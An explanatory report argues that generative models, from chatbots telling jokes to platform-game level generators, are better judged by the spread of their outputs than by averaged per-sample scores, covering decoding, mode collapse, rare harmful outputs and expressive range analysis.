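# Evaluating a generative model by its whole output distribution

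## What an output distribution is and what single samples leave out

A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text, pictures or game levels, and it can produce many different outputs from the same input. Its output distribution is the set of possible outputs together with the probability of each. In most evaluations, a person or a program scores each output by itself and the evaluator reports the average, which this report calls per-sample evaluation. Since 2010, researchers in procedural content generation (PCG), the making of game content such as levels or maps by algorithm, have also used a method called expressive range analysis (ERA). They generate thousands of levels, score each on a few descriptive metrics and plot how the scores spread, to see what a generator tends to make and what it never makes.

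The average score of single samples can miss how varied a model's outputs are. Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to every joke by either of two writers. One writer picks at random from a thousand jokes each time, and the other always tells the same joke. An audience would notice the difference by the second joke, but if the judge scores each joke without regard to the others, both writers will average 8 however many jokes the judge hears.

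The second writer only mildly exaggerates an early chatbot. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten wordings and a fresh conversation for each request. Of the 1,008 jokes they got, 25 jokes accounted for 917, and one about a scarecrow who wins an award came up 140 times. Every reply was grammatical, and the 25 were all existing jokes that can be found online, so a judge reading a single reply would have had little to object to. Newer models can also repeat themselves. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) prints four replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each written with a different secret word in play. All four are the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, which was fourth on the 2023 list. With no secret word, the model told a joke about a library. These examples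 are anecdotal and don't show how often the model repeats a joke.

### From probabilities to text

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or piece of a word), given the words so far. Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". In a toy vocabulary of four words, the model computes a raw score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

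The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, the continuation "all the" has a probability of about 0.34. Doing this for every possible text would give the output distribution for that prompt. Nobody can write it out in full, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, but anyone who can run the model can sample from it.

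The decoding method is the rule for picking each word, and it has a large effect on variety. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Random sampling picks each word with the probability the model assigns it. Temperature changes these probabilities by dividing the raw scores by a number τ before applying softmax. At τ = 1 nothing changes. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Nucleus sampling, another common method, draws at random from only the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. It leaves out very improbable words because there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one often enough to produce odd sentences,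 even though each word is rare.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports the share of two-word sequences that were distinct in text generated by OLMo, an open language model. The share was 0.32 under greedy decoding, 0.53 under nucleus sampling and 0.57 under plain sampling, compared with 0.71 in the training data. The output distribution therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the trained model, as Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. Under greedy decoding, any language model gives the same output every time for a given prompt, whatever it has learned.

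Some generators produce samples but no usable probabilities. Launchpad, the platform-game generator on which researchers first tried ERA, turns random choices into levels, and its output distribution is how often it produces each level. Diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanked-out text and fill in many positions at once, have much the same limitation. Franca and Tong explain that computing the probability of a given text would require summing over all the possible paths to it, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the text's length and the number of steps. Evaluators have to estimate everything about such systems from samples.

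### What training does to the distribution

Training sets the probabilities, and it goes in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next word across billions of words of text. The result is a base model, whose output distribution imitates text at large. All training after that is post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the word prediction on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses.
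- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one recent form the score comes from checking an answer to a maths or logic problem against the known solution.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its score from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses.
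- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but skips the reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Alignment fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as people want. Most companies don't release the intermediate stages of their models, but the developers of OLMo 2 released a seven-billion-parameter version at four points: the base model, then after SFT, after DPO and after RL. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) gave all four the same 300 prompts and drew ten responses per prompt from each.

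The training stages affect the variety of a model's outputs differently. Pretraining and SFT train the model to match a distribution, and they penalise it heavily for assigning a tiny probability to something a person actually wrote. RL trains the model to raise a score. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, but the score itself doesn't specify the range of things the model should be able to say.

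### One prompt and many prompts

An output distribution can belong to one prompt or to a stated range of prompts. For the single prompt "Tell me a joke", it is the probability of each possible reply. For a range, it is each reply's probability averaged over the prompts. If a model has exactly one joke per topic, its pooled replies to a thousand topics look varied, but someone who asks twice about cats gets the same joke twice. Jentzsch and Kersting pooled replies to ten wordings of one request and saw no noticeable effect of the wording, so their count is probably close to what a single prompt would have given.

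The same distinction matters in safety testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe that most safety evaluations vary the inputs by collecting many prompts or searching for adversarial ones, but sample only one or a few outputs per prompt.

An evaluator who looks only at single samples can miss three failures. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs repeat or resemble one another more than those of the distribution it is meant to match. Narrowed variety, which alignment fine-tuning may cause, means that the finished model gives fewer kinds of answer than the base model did, or than people do. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that even leading models are much less diverse than humans, especially after extensive alignment and post-training. These two failures overlap, but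 narrowing can be deliberate, as when a developer trains a model not to insult people. The third failure is rare harmful output, where a model handles a dangerous request safely almost every time but unsafely once in some thousands of tries.

### Why an average cannot measure variety

Write *G*(*x*) for the probability that a generator *G* produces the output *x*, and *s*(*x*) for the score that a judge gives to *x*. Suppose the score is fixed, which means that it depends on the output alone, and not on which generator made it or what else that generator makes. The expected score of the generator is then

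average(*G*) = Σ *G*(*x*) · *s*(*x*),

with the sum running over all possible outputs. This expression is linear in *G*. If a coin toss decides whether generator A or generator B answers, the expected score of the combination lies exactly halfway between A's and B's.

Mixing two generators can create variety that neither has alone. A generator that always repeats one output has no variety, but choosing between two such generators by coin toss gives some if their outputs differ. So any sensible measure of variety has to be zero for every single-output generator and positive for an even mixture of two with different outputs.

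Suppose the average of some fixed score *s* over a generator's outputs always equaled the generator's variety. A generator that always produces *x* has an average score of *s*(*x*) and a variety of zero, so *s*(*x*) must be zero. The same is true for every other output, so the average score is zero for every generator. But the mixture should have positive variety, so no such score exists. This holds however good the judge is, even for a panel of comedians or the most capable language model, as long as the score for each joke is fixed.

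Linearity also means that an average can never exceed the best single score. Franca and Tong note that a generator reaches this maximum by putting all its probability on a best-scoring output. If one of the first writer's thousand jokes had scored 8.1 and the rest 8, the writer could have raised the average by keeping only that joke. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation about RL, where the average score is the training objective and a single response is enough to maximise a single-number reward.

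Franca and Tong tested this on generative perplexity, a popular score for diffusion language models. It measures how predictable a text is to an older language model, usually GPT-2 large, and lower scores are better. They built an untrained sampler that lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order, over and over, so every draw is identical. It scored 19.6, while Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7 and real web text scored 17.1. Much of this is due to a poor scorer, since the text is gibberish and three of the four language models used as judges ranked it below every trained system.

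A trained model called CoBit-M is closer to the joke writers. Its samples shared far more phrases with one another than those of any other trained model on the same corpus (an overlap score of 0.545, compared with at most 0.14 for the rest), and it came last of twelve on measures that compare whole collections of text. Yet Nemotron, the judge that Franca and Tong recommend, ranked it third. Human raters ranked it ninth, but they made only 300 comparisons of short extracts across all the systems, which is only enough to sort the systems into broad tiers.

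*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) considers a judge who has to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a sentence. If human sentences are spread evenly over some set, the judge will be wrong half the time whether the model reproduces that distribution perfectly or only ever produces one sentence from the set. To detect the difference, the paper combines human ratings with the probability the model assigns to each sentence, which the judge cannot see. In a test on a system that writes news headlines, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised human-judged quality from 0.58 to 0.92, where 1 means that the headlines cannot be distinguished from human ones using raters' scores. The diversity score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, a loss that the human ratings alone would not have revealed.

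The proof rules out measuring variety with an average, but an evaluator can still score outputs one at a time and look at more than the average. If the evaluator measures the length of each joke, the second writer's lengths have no spread, while the first writer's almost certainly do. Spread is not linear (the variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average), so the proof does not apply to it. ERA relies on this. A judge can also look at several outputs together. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had crowd workers rate whole sets of responses for diversity. That worked, but workers struggled with sets of more than ten and gave varied sets lower ratings when their quality was low.

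Per-sample evaluation does target the right quantity for harmful outputs. If a harmful output scores 1 and any other output scores 0, the average score is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful output when the model answers once. This is known as the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues define their measure of risk this way. When per-sample evaluation fails here, it is because there are too few samples.

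In practice the shortage is severe. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no trick to get round the safety training, to five fairly small open models. They compared one greedy reply with 10,000 random samples per request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
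| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the right-hand column if even one reply in 10,000 is harmful, or if the automated judge wrongly flags one, so the column doesn't estimate how often users encounter harm. But even at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a million such queries a day should expect about one harmful output daily. Greedy decoding is a worse problem than having too few samples, because it returns the same reply each time and repeating the test never reveals the others.

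### A judge who knows the old jokes

One objection is that a judge could mark down jokes that everyone has heard, so the second writer, who only tells the scarecrow joke, would score badly on a single hearing. For example, the joke scorer in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a humour-writing competition for language models, rates individual jokes on features that include "Avoid Cliche" and "Fresh Perspective". It gave a pun about tyre air and inflation 0.6 for "Avoid Cliche" and 0.0 for "Fresh Perspective".

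A judge with a list of ChatGPT's 25 favourite jokes would have caught the 2023 version at once. But the list came from asking for a thousand jokes and counting the replies, so the judge would be using information about the distribution that somebody else had already gathered. *Antislop* (2025), a system that also depends on such information, compares a model's text with a corpus of human writing to find the words and phrases the model overuses, then bans them. One configuration bans 300 two-word phrases in the first pass. People use these phrases too, so no single output could show that the model overuses them.

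If the list stays fixed, the score is fixed too, and the proof applies as before. A writer who tells only one joke gets full marks for freshness every time if that joke isn't on the list, while a writer with a thousand well-known jokes does badly. The judge measures how common a joke is in the world (or was among last year's models), not how often this writer repeats it.

Suppose instead that the judge keeps the list up to date by watching the writer, and scores each joke as 1 minus the probability that this writer tells it. The average score is the probability that two jokes from the same writer differ, which is 0.999 for the first writer and 0 for the second. This average measures variety well, but the score now depends on *G*, so it is no longer a fixed per-sample score. The judge has to study the whole distribution to compute it.

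### The claim about reinforcement learning

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) applies this idea to RL training. Bajaj uses the term for any case in which a system is failing, its measurements look the same as they would if it were working, and no other signal reveals the failure. One of the four training-time examples is mode collapse under RL, in which the model settles on a small region of possible outputs that score well. The reward rises, the measured distance from the starting model levels off, and each output still looks good by itself. Bajaj therefore argues that quality metrics that score outputs one at a time cannot detect the collapse, and that it shows only in properties such as diversity or task coverage, which most standard RLHF training does not measure.

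Bajaj supports this example with an argument but no measurements. Elsewhere the paper cites what it calls a concrete case from *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weekly windows while a diversity score fell from 0.200 to 0.030. That case is a simulation. Pandey generated 100 outputs per window, drew them from 20 categories at first and 3 at the end, and held accuracy steady by design. The result illustrates what such a collapse would look like on a dashboard, but it cannot show that accuracy stays flat when a real system collapses. Pandey also describes a production recommender that grew repetitive for a week or two while its usual metrics looked healthy, but does not publish the data.

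The linearity argument supports only part of Bajaj's claim. It shows that no average of fixed scores can equal variety, but a real collapse may well change some of those averages, such as the typical length of a reply or the share of replies that are refusals. Whether it usually does is an empirical question. The blindness also need not be permanent. Bajaj distinguishes structural blindness, where no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists but nobody uses it. By that definition, blindness to mode collapse in RL looks incidental, because training already generates many outputs and a developer could compare them with one another with modest extra work.

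## Expressive range analysis of game generators

Expressive range analysis grew out of work on Launchpad, a generator of levels for two-dimensional platform games such as *Super Mario World*. In *Rhythm-Based Level Generation for 2D Platformers*, Smith, Treanor and colleagues (2009) argued for its variety mainly by printing sample levels and counting options. Launchpad had 14 kinds of geometry for a jump and five for a run, plus three types of rhythm, four lengths and three densities. A rival generator had only five hand-made sections to rearrange. They concluded that quantitative ways of analysing levels would be extremely useful and that, as far as they knew, nobody had explored any.

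In *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010), Smith and Whitehead proposed a way to evaluate a generator by the range of levels it makes. They argued against judging generators by quantity or speed, because a program that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is useless if many of them are effectively identical. They thought sample levels were informative, but samples don't show the full range of what a generator makes, or how that range changes with the settings. Samples can also be chosen selectively. In the textbook chapter *Evaluating content generators*, Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis ask what you can learn about a generator from five impressive levels if you ignored 50 others to find them.

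Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems*, surveyed papers introducing 86 level generators. Expressive range analysis was common enough to get its own category, but discussing how a sample of levels looks was still the second most popular kind of evaluation. They defend discussing samples as a way to give readers a feel for a system, but point out that a generator may make billions of levels and a paper can print only a handful.

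### The four steps

Smith and Whitehead's method goes as follows:

1. Choose metrics that each give a level a number.
2. Run the generator many times and score every level.
3. Plot the scores as a two-dimensional histogram, with one metric on each axis and the colour of each cell showing how many levels landed there.
4. Change the generator's settings, repeat the process and compare the charts.

Choosing the metrics, the first step, needs the most judgement. Smith and Whitehead want metrics that describe the whole level and are "emergent" from the generator's point of view. Cook, Gow and Colton, who introduced a tool for analysing generators in *Danesh* (2016), take this to mean that a metric's value should depend on the output and not be something you could work out from the generator's code. A later paper by Cook, Gow and colleagues, also called *Danesh*, gives the example of a generator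 with a setting for how often treasure appears. Counting the treasure in each level would mostly confirm that the setting works, but measuring how close the treasure lies to enemies and traps might reveal something the designer didn't know.

The 2009 paper had included histograms of how well each of 1,000 levels matched what the designer had requested. The new method also counted levels, but by properties that the designer had not requested.

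### How Launchpad builds a level

Launchpad starts from the rhythm of the player's button presses. It builds each level out of rhythm groups, short stretches of challenge separated by a small platform where the player can rest. A rhythm lasts 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds, and its density, or how closely the beats are spaced, is low, medium or high. The beats can be regular, random or "swing", which alternates short and long gaps. In one rhythm, the player might run for five seconds and jump at the two-second and four-second marks.

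A grammar, which is a set of replacement rules, then turns each action into a physical part of the level. A jump can become a gap, an enemy, a spring, a fall to a lower platform or a simple hop up or down. A wait can become a moving platform or a stomper, a hazard the player must time a run past. A model of the game's physics removes options that won't fit. If jumping a flat gap takes half a second and bouncing off a spring takes one and a half, the generator can use the gap but not the spring when the next jump is due a second later. Every level is therefore playable, but the rhythm also limits the geometry in ways that are hard to foresee.

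Finally, Launchpad makes a large pool of candidate levels (1,000 in the original version) and ranks them with two programs called critics. One measures how closely a level follows a line the designer drew. The other compares the level's mix of components with the mix the designer asked for.

### Linearity and leniency

The first metric, linearity, measures how well a level's platforms fit a straight line, which may slope. The program takes the midpoint of each platform, fits a line by linear regression and averages the vertical distances from it:

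linearity = (1/*n*) · Σ |*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*|,

where *n* is the number of platforms, *yᵢ* is the height of a platform's midpoint and *ŷᵢ* is the height of the line at that place. Smith and Whitehead then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Confusingly, 0 means highly linear and 1 means highly non-linear. Five evenly spaced platforms at heights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a staircase and score 0, because the line passes through every midpoint. Platforms at heights 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0 lie 1.92 units from their line on average, before rescaling.

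Leniency describes how forgiving a level is. Smith and Whitehead avoided calling it difficulty, which is subjective and depends on the order in which obstacles come. They scored each component by intuition, with higher numbers meaning less lenient:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Gap, enemy or fall | +1.0 |
| Spring or stomper | +0.5 |
| Moving platform | −0.5 |
| Jump with no gap | −1.0 |

They do not state how these combine into one score for the level. It can't be a plain sum, because one of their example levels scores 0.95 and any sum of these numbers is a multiple of 0.5. An average fits, since their chart runs from −1 to 1. On that reading, an invented level with two gaps, an enemy, a spring and a jump with no gap has a leniency of

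(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 1) / 5 = 0.5,

which puts it on the unforgiving side.

*Expressive Design Tools* (Smith, 2012), a dissertation, gives an explicit formula with new scores and a reversed scale, so higher means more lenient. Gaps and falls score 0, enemies 0.25, springs and stompers 0.5, moving platforms 0.75 and jumps with no gap 1. The program multiplies each score by the time the player has to react, adds the results and divides by the length of the level. If the invented level lasts ten seconds and the player has two seconds to react to each component, the leniency is 2 × (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.35, again somewhat harsh.

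### What 10,000 levels showed

Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels without the critics, weighting every component equally and allowing every rhythm. A chart of the levels showed a slight bias towards less lenient levels and a clear bias towards linear ones. The leniency bias arose because more of the component types are harsh than gentle.

They traced the second to a detail added late in development. Early levels had no recognisable patterns, whereas human designers often repeat a piece of geometry several times in a row. So the developers made a component slightly more likely to reappear once the generator had used it in a rhythm group. A jump up to a higher platform therefore tended to lead to more jumps up, forming a staircase, which is a straight line. Smith and Whitehead write that without the analysis they would never have realised that such a small change had such large effects.

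In 2010 they believed this was the cause, but they did not report switching the rule off to check. Smith did so in 2012, with 20,000 levels, and the result only partly supported the explanation. Non-linear levels became slightly more common, as expected, but the larger change was that the range of leniency shrank greatly. When the generator picks components independently, harsh and gentle ones tend to cancel out, so most levels land near the middle. When it repeats components, some levels are nearly all gaps and others have hardly any, so more levels land at the extremes. Repetition within levels therefore increased variety across the collection, at least in leniency.

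The two charts aren't directly comparable. By 2012 Launchpad could also repeat whole rhythm groups, and Smith switched off both kinds of repetition together. Smith also replaced the linearity formula with R², the share of the variation in height explained by the fitted line, so 1 now meant highly linear. R² doesn't depend on the size of the bumps. Platforms at heights 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0 are almost flat, and almost perfectly linear by the 2010 formula, but their R² is 0, the same as for the zigzag between 0 and 4. The 2012 chart has a cluster of levels at its least linear end. Smith attributes this to components that change the height a lot, but nearly flat levels would score there too.

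Changing the settings one at a time gave further results in the 2010 paper:

- **Rhythm type.** Regular rhythms gave the widest variety, with no sharp peak. Swing and random rhythms were more constraining, probably because some of their jumps leave too little time for a spring or a fall. In the 2012 version random rhythms were about as varied as regular ones, and only swing was narrow.
- **Density.** Denser rhythms gave more linear levels, since more actions mean more chances for the repetition rule to operate. Leniency hardly changed.
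- **Length.** Longer rhythms also gave more linear levels, and slightly more lenient ones.
- **Components.** Favouring enemies or flat gaps produced mostly linear levels. Favouring springs and falls produced less linear ones.

All these charts show Launchpad's levels before critics filter them for the designer. When Smith and Whitehead turned the critics back on, only about 100 of the 10,000 levels met a critic's threshold. With a flat line as the target, the levels that passed the line critic were highly linear, while those that passed the component critic still covered a good range of both metrics. The choice of critic helps determine the final output distribution, as the decoding method does for a language model, so an evaluator has to decide whether to chart the levels before or after this filter.

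### Why looking at levels did not reveal the bias

The fault was how often the generator produced staircases. Each staircase was acceptable on its own, since it was playable and a designer might well have drawn it by hand. A single level gives almost no information about frequency. Suppose the developers expected 40% of levels to be nearly straight and the true figure was 60%. Five samples would then contain three straight levels on average instead of two, and nobody could tell those cases apart by eye.

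Judging levels one at a time had led to the bias. The developers saw that each level in the early output lacked patterns, so they added the repetition rule, which was an improvement by the standard they were using.

A developer could probably have caught this without a two-dimensional chart, by comparing average linearity over 10,000 levels before and after the change. The most important step was measuring a property that nobody had set out to control, on a sample large enough to trust. The effect on leniency is a better argument for plotting the spread, since the average can stay the same while more levels land at the extremes.

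### Empty cells

An empty cell on the chart means that no level in the sample had those scores, but the generator may still be able to make one. If a kind of level has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will miss it about 37% of the time. The chance of missing it falls to 5% when the probability is about 3 in 10,000. Shaker and colleagues suggest generating larger and larger samples until the chart stops changing, which is sensible for the overall shape but can easily miss very rare levels. They also warn that these charts are not mathematical proofs of variety.

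Some of a generator's limits are clear from its algorithm. Launchpad never makes levels with branching paths or levels where the player has to turn back, because its method has no way to build them. The chart doesn't show this limit, since neither axis measures branching or backtracking.

Another approach is to request the missing levels directly. In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) used Sturgeon, a generator that searches for a level layout satisfying a set of constraints. They cut *Super Mario Bros.* levels into 2,302 segments and plotted them on a grid by the number of non-background tiles and hazards. Then they picked cells with fewer than ten levels and used Sturgeon to generate a level with exactly the tile and hazard counts of each chosen cell, using only local tile patterns found in the originals.

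Under the strictest rule for matching patterns, 177 of 200 attempts to generate a level in a targeted cell succeeded, 2 failed and 21 timed out after 15 minutes. Under the loosest rule, 313 of 315 succeeded and 2 failed. When Bazzaz and Cooper ran the same generator at random, it covered noticeably less of the chart. Much of the space that random sampling left blank was therefore reachable, and it was blank because levels there were improbable. The success rates overstate this a little, because some of the targeted cells already held a few levels. The timeouts are inconclusive, because the solver neither found a level nor ruled one out.

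### Levels that share a cell

A full cell has a different problem, because levels with the same scores can play quite differently. By the 2010 formulas, a flat level with ten enemies and a flat level with ten gaps both have a linearity of 0 and a leniency of 1, so they fall in the same cell. Order doesn't affect an average either, so a run of gaps followed by a run of easy jumps scores the same as the two alternating. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) argues more generally that such metrics fail to capture what characterises a piece of content, so comparing two pieces by their scores is often misleading. Better metrics can reduce the problem, but players may not notice what they measure.

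Smith tried a second method that compares rhythm groups directly. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of components into another, weighting some changes more heavily than others, and clusters groups that are few changes apart. When Smith applied it to 4,000 rhythm groups, the largest clusters contained a great many stompers, probably because of a quirk in the grammar. When the player waits, moves and waits again, the generator can place a moving platform, but the first wait and move also qualify for a stomper, so stompers had more chances to appear than intended. The linearity and leniency chart could not have isolated this problem, because stompers and springs have the same leniency score. The second method still treated some visibly different groups as identical when they shared a pattern of jumps but placed the platforms differently.

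### Danesh

Smith and Whitehead's fourth step is slow by hand, since each new setting needs a new sample and a new chart. Danesh, a free plugin for the game-development program Unity, automates it. A developer labels the parts of the code that generate, display, measure and control a level. Danesh shows a slider for each numerical setting and plots a histogram for any two metrics. After moving a slider, the user can run the analysis again and see how the distribution of levels has changed. The first version generated 2,000 levels per chart, because 10,000 took too long for interactive use, and the later version generates 500 by default. Smaller samples make the tool faster but leave more histogram cells empty by chance.

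Hovering over a point on the chart shows a level with those scores. This helps when levels in the same cell differ, since the user can see what an outlier looks like, but one example can't show how much the other levels in the cell vary.

Danesh can also randomise the settings for every level, using a sample ten times larger by default, to show what the generator might do under any settings. Cook and colleagues say that an empty area on this chart "can suggest" that no settings will produce levels there, but the sample can miss unusual combinations of settings as well as unusual levels. Users can click on a promising point to load the settings that produced it, but those settings may not regularly produce such levels, because the point could have been a fluke.

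A generator's sliders can be misleading because equal movements don't always change the output by equal amounts. One of the sample generators in Danesh makes caves by filling a grid at random and then letting each square become solid or empty depending on its neighbours. Raising the initial chance of a solid square from 0.2 to 0.3 slightly changes how much of the finished cave is solid. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 has a much larger effect, and raising it past 0.5 has none. Danesh can measure this relationship and rescale the slider so that equal movements produce roughly equal changes in the caves.

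Users can also enter the scores they want and have Danesh search for suitable settings. The search compares a sample's average scores with the target and ignores the spread. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore rate a generator whose levels vary enormously and one whose levels hardly vary as equally good matches, and return either.

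## Choosing the axes, and whether players notice what they measure

The main weakness of an expressive range chart is that it shows only the differences its two metrics measure. Smith and Whitehead's formulas put a level of simple hops that climbs steadily in the same cell as one that descends steadily, although a player would tell them apart at a glance. A generator that made only climbing levels would therefore produce the same chart as one that made both kinds equally often.

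Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, point out that a generator can look diverse on the two plotted metrics while all its levels are alike on a third. They found that researchers seldom justify their choice of metrics and often just reuse linearity and leniency. Studies that use the same metric names may still calculate them differently. For example, researchers have calculated leniency as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies, and linearity in top-down dungeons by counting the paths between doors.

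Choosing the axes is easy for designers who already know which properties they care about. In *Designer Difficulties*, Shields, Withington and Melcer (2025) charted systems that adjust a game's difficulty to suit the player. They found the charts effective for checking whether a game in development meets its designers' goals, and for retuning it. The choice of axes matters much more when a researcher uses a chart to argue that one generator is more varied than another in general.

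### Charting more metrics

One solution is to plot every pair of metrics. *Expanding Expressive Range* (Summerville, 2018) introduced corner plots to level generation. A corner plot is a grid of charts, with the distribution of each metric along the diagonal and each pair of metrics in the other positions. With *n* metrics there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four metrics give 6 pairs and 18 metrics give 153.

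A pattern that involves three metrics may not show up when they are plotted in pairs. Suppose a generator gives each level either none or exactly two of enemies, gaps and treasure, with all four possibilities equally likely. On the chart for enemies and gaps, a quarter of the levels have both, a quarter have neither, a quarter have enemies but no gaps, and a quarter have gaps but no enemies. The other two charts look just as even. Yet the generator never produces half of the eight possible combinations, including a level with all three.

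Summerville also proposed e-distance, which compares two collections of levels on all the metrics at once. Write *d*(*A*, *B*) for the average distance between the scores of a random level from collection *A* and a random level from collection *B*. Then

e-distance = 2 · *d*(*A*, *B*) − *d*(*A*, *A*) − *d*(*B*, *B*).

The e-distance is zero only if the two collections have the same distribution of scores. Suppose half of a game's original levels score 0 on some metric and half score 1, while a generator's levels all score 0.5. The averages are identical, but the e-distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which reflects a loss of variety that doesn't show up in the averages.

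Summerville wanted such comparisons because researchers had begun training generators on existing levels. They commonly said that they aimed to learn the original design, but they had done little to check whether the generators had learned it. An evaluator can use the original levels as a reference distribution for the generator's variety. The evaluator can then identify a generator that is too varied, instead of treating any wider spread as an improvement.

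### Choosing a pair

Withington and Tokarchuk looked for a principled way to pick two metrics. They used 9,015 *Super Mario Bros.* levels, of which nine generators had made 1,000 each and 15 came from the original game. They measured 18 properties of every level, half from its layout and half from the behaviour of an automated player, and gave each of the 153 pairs three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Fitness independence.** Playable levels should appear all over the chart. Withington and Tokarchuk divided each chart into a 20-by-20 grid, found the average share of a level that the automated player could complete in each cell, and averaged over the cells.
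- **Mutual correlation.** The two metrics should not repeat each other. The score is 1 − |*ρ*|, where *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one metric rises or falls with the other.
- **Alternative metric correlation.** The pair should reflect the 16 metrics left off the chart. For each of those, they took its stronger correlation with either plotted metric, ignoring the sign, and then averaged the 16 results.

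The pair with the best average rank was density (the number of places Mario can stand relative to the level's length) and the automated player's average height during its run. It scored 0.50, 0.99 and 0.55. The worst pair was the number of solid tiles and the number of contacts between solid tiles, which are nearly the same measurement.

The criteria often conflicted. The number of empty tiles and the length of the longest jump were almost uncorrelated, scoring 0.997, but that pair ranked last of the 153 on fitness independence. Withington and Tokarchuk listed the top five pairs on each criterion and on average rank. Pairs that mixed a layout metric with a play metric took 15 of the 20 places. None of the listed pairs included linearity, which was measured with a simplified version that counts solid tiles lying side by side.

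No pair scored above 0.61 on the third criterion. The best pair overall scored 0.55, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 30% of the variation in another metric's ranks. So this procedure can help researchers avoid a bad chart, but levels can still be alike in many ways that even the best pair of axes misses. The procedure also can't account for properties outside the list of 18. And the ranking came from pooling nine generators, which a designer working on one game will rarely have.

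Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022), in *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, compare the sequences of actions that a planning program takes in different levels instead of the levels' layouts. They wanted a measure of diversity that works for any game. The drawback is that two levels would count as alike if they looked different but required the same moves.

### Generative shift

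Hervé, Withington and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis*, combined thirteen metrics instead of choosing two. They studied programs that build a village on an existing landscape in the game *Minecraft*. The metrics describe what a player can see from a given spot, such as the size and shape of the visible area. They then used principal component analysis to find the two weighted combinations of the metrics that capture the most variation, and used these as the axes. Each point on the chart represents a spot on the map.

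The generative shift of a spot is how far it moves on the chart when a program adds a village to the landscape. A spot that moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6) has a shift of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A designer can rank the spots by shift and visit the ones that changed most. This suits commercial games, which often build a map in several steps, because the designer can see what each step changed.

The combined axes are harder to interpret than linearity or leniency, as Hervé and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger limitation for studying output distributions is that all the points on a chart come from one map. The chart shows variety within a single output, so it can't distinguish a program that builds the same village on that landscape every time from one whose villages differ between runs. An evaluator would have to repeat the analysis over many runs to tell the two apart.

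### Filling the empty cells

Quality-diversity search uses the chart as a target. Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, describe a family of algorithms that look for a large set of good levels that differ from one another. The best known is MAP-Elites, which works like this:

1. Make some random levels and score each for quality and for the properties on the axes.
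2. Put each level in its cell. If the cell already holds a level, keep the better of the two.
3. Pick a stored level at random, alter it or combine it with another, and put the result in its cell by the same rule.
4. Repeat until the time runs out or enough of the grid is full.

Bazzaz and Cooper reversed this by choosing a sparse cell first and then building a level to fit it. They ran each of three rules for matching tile patterns for 12 hours, always choosing from the cells with the fewest levels. The strictest rule took 150 seconds per successful level on average, and the loosest took about one second. The loosest rule filled more of the chart but allowed odder structures. Without target counts, it did poorly at making levels that were both playable and interesting. They measured interest by adding the length of the player's path to the number of jumps.

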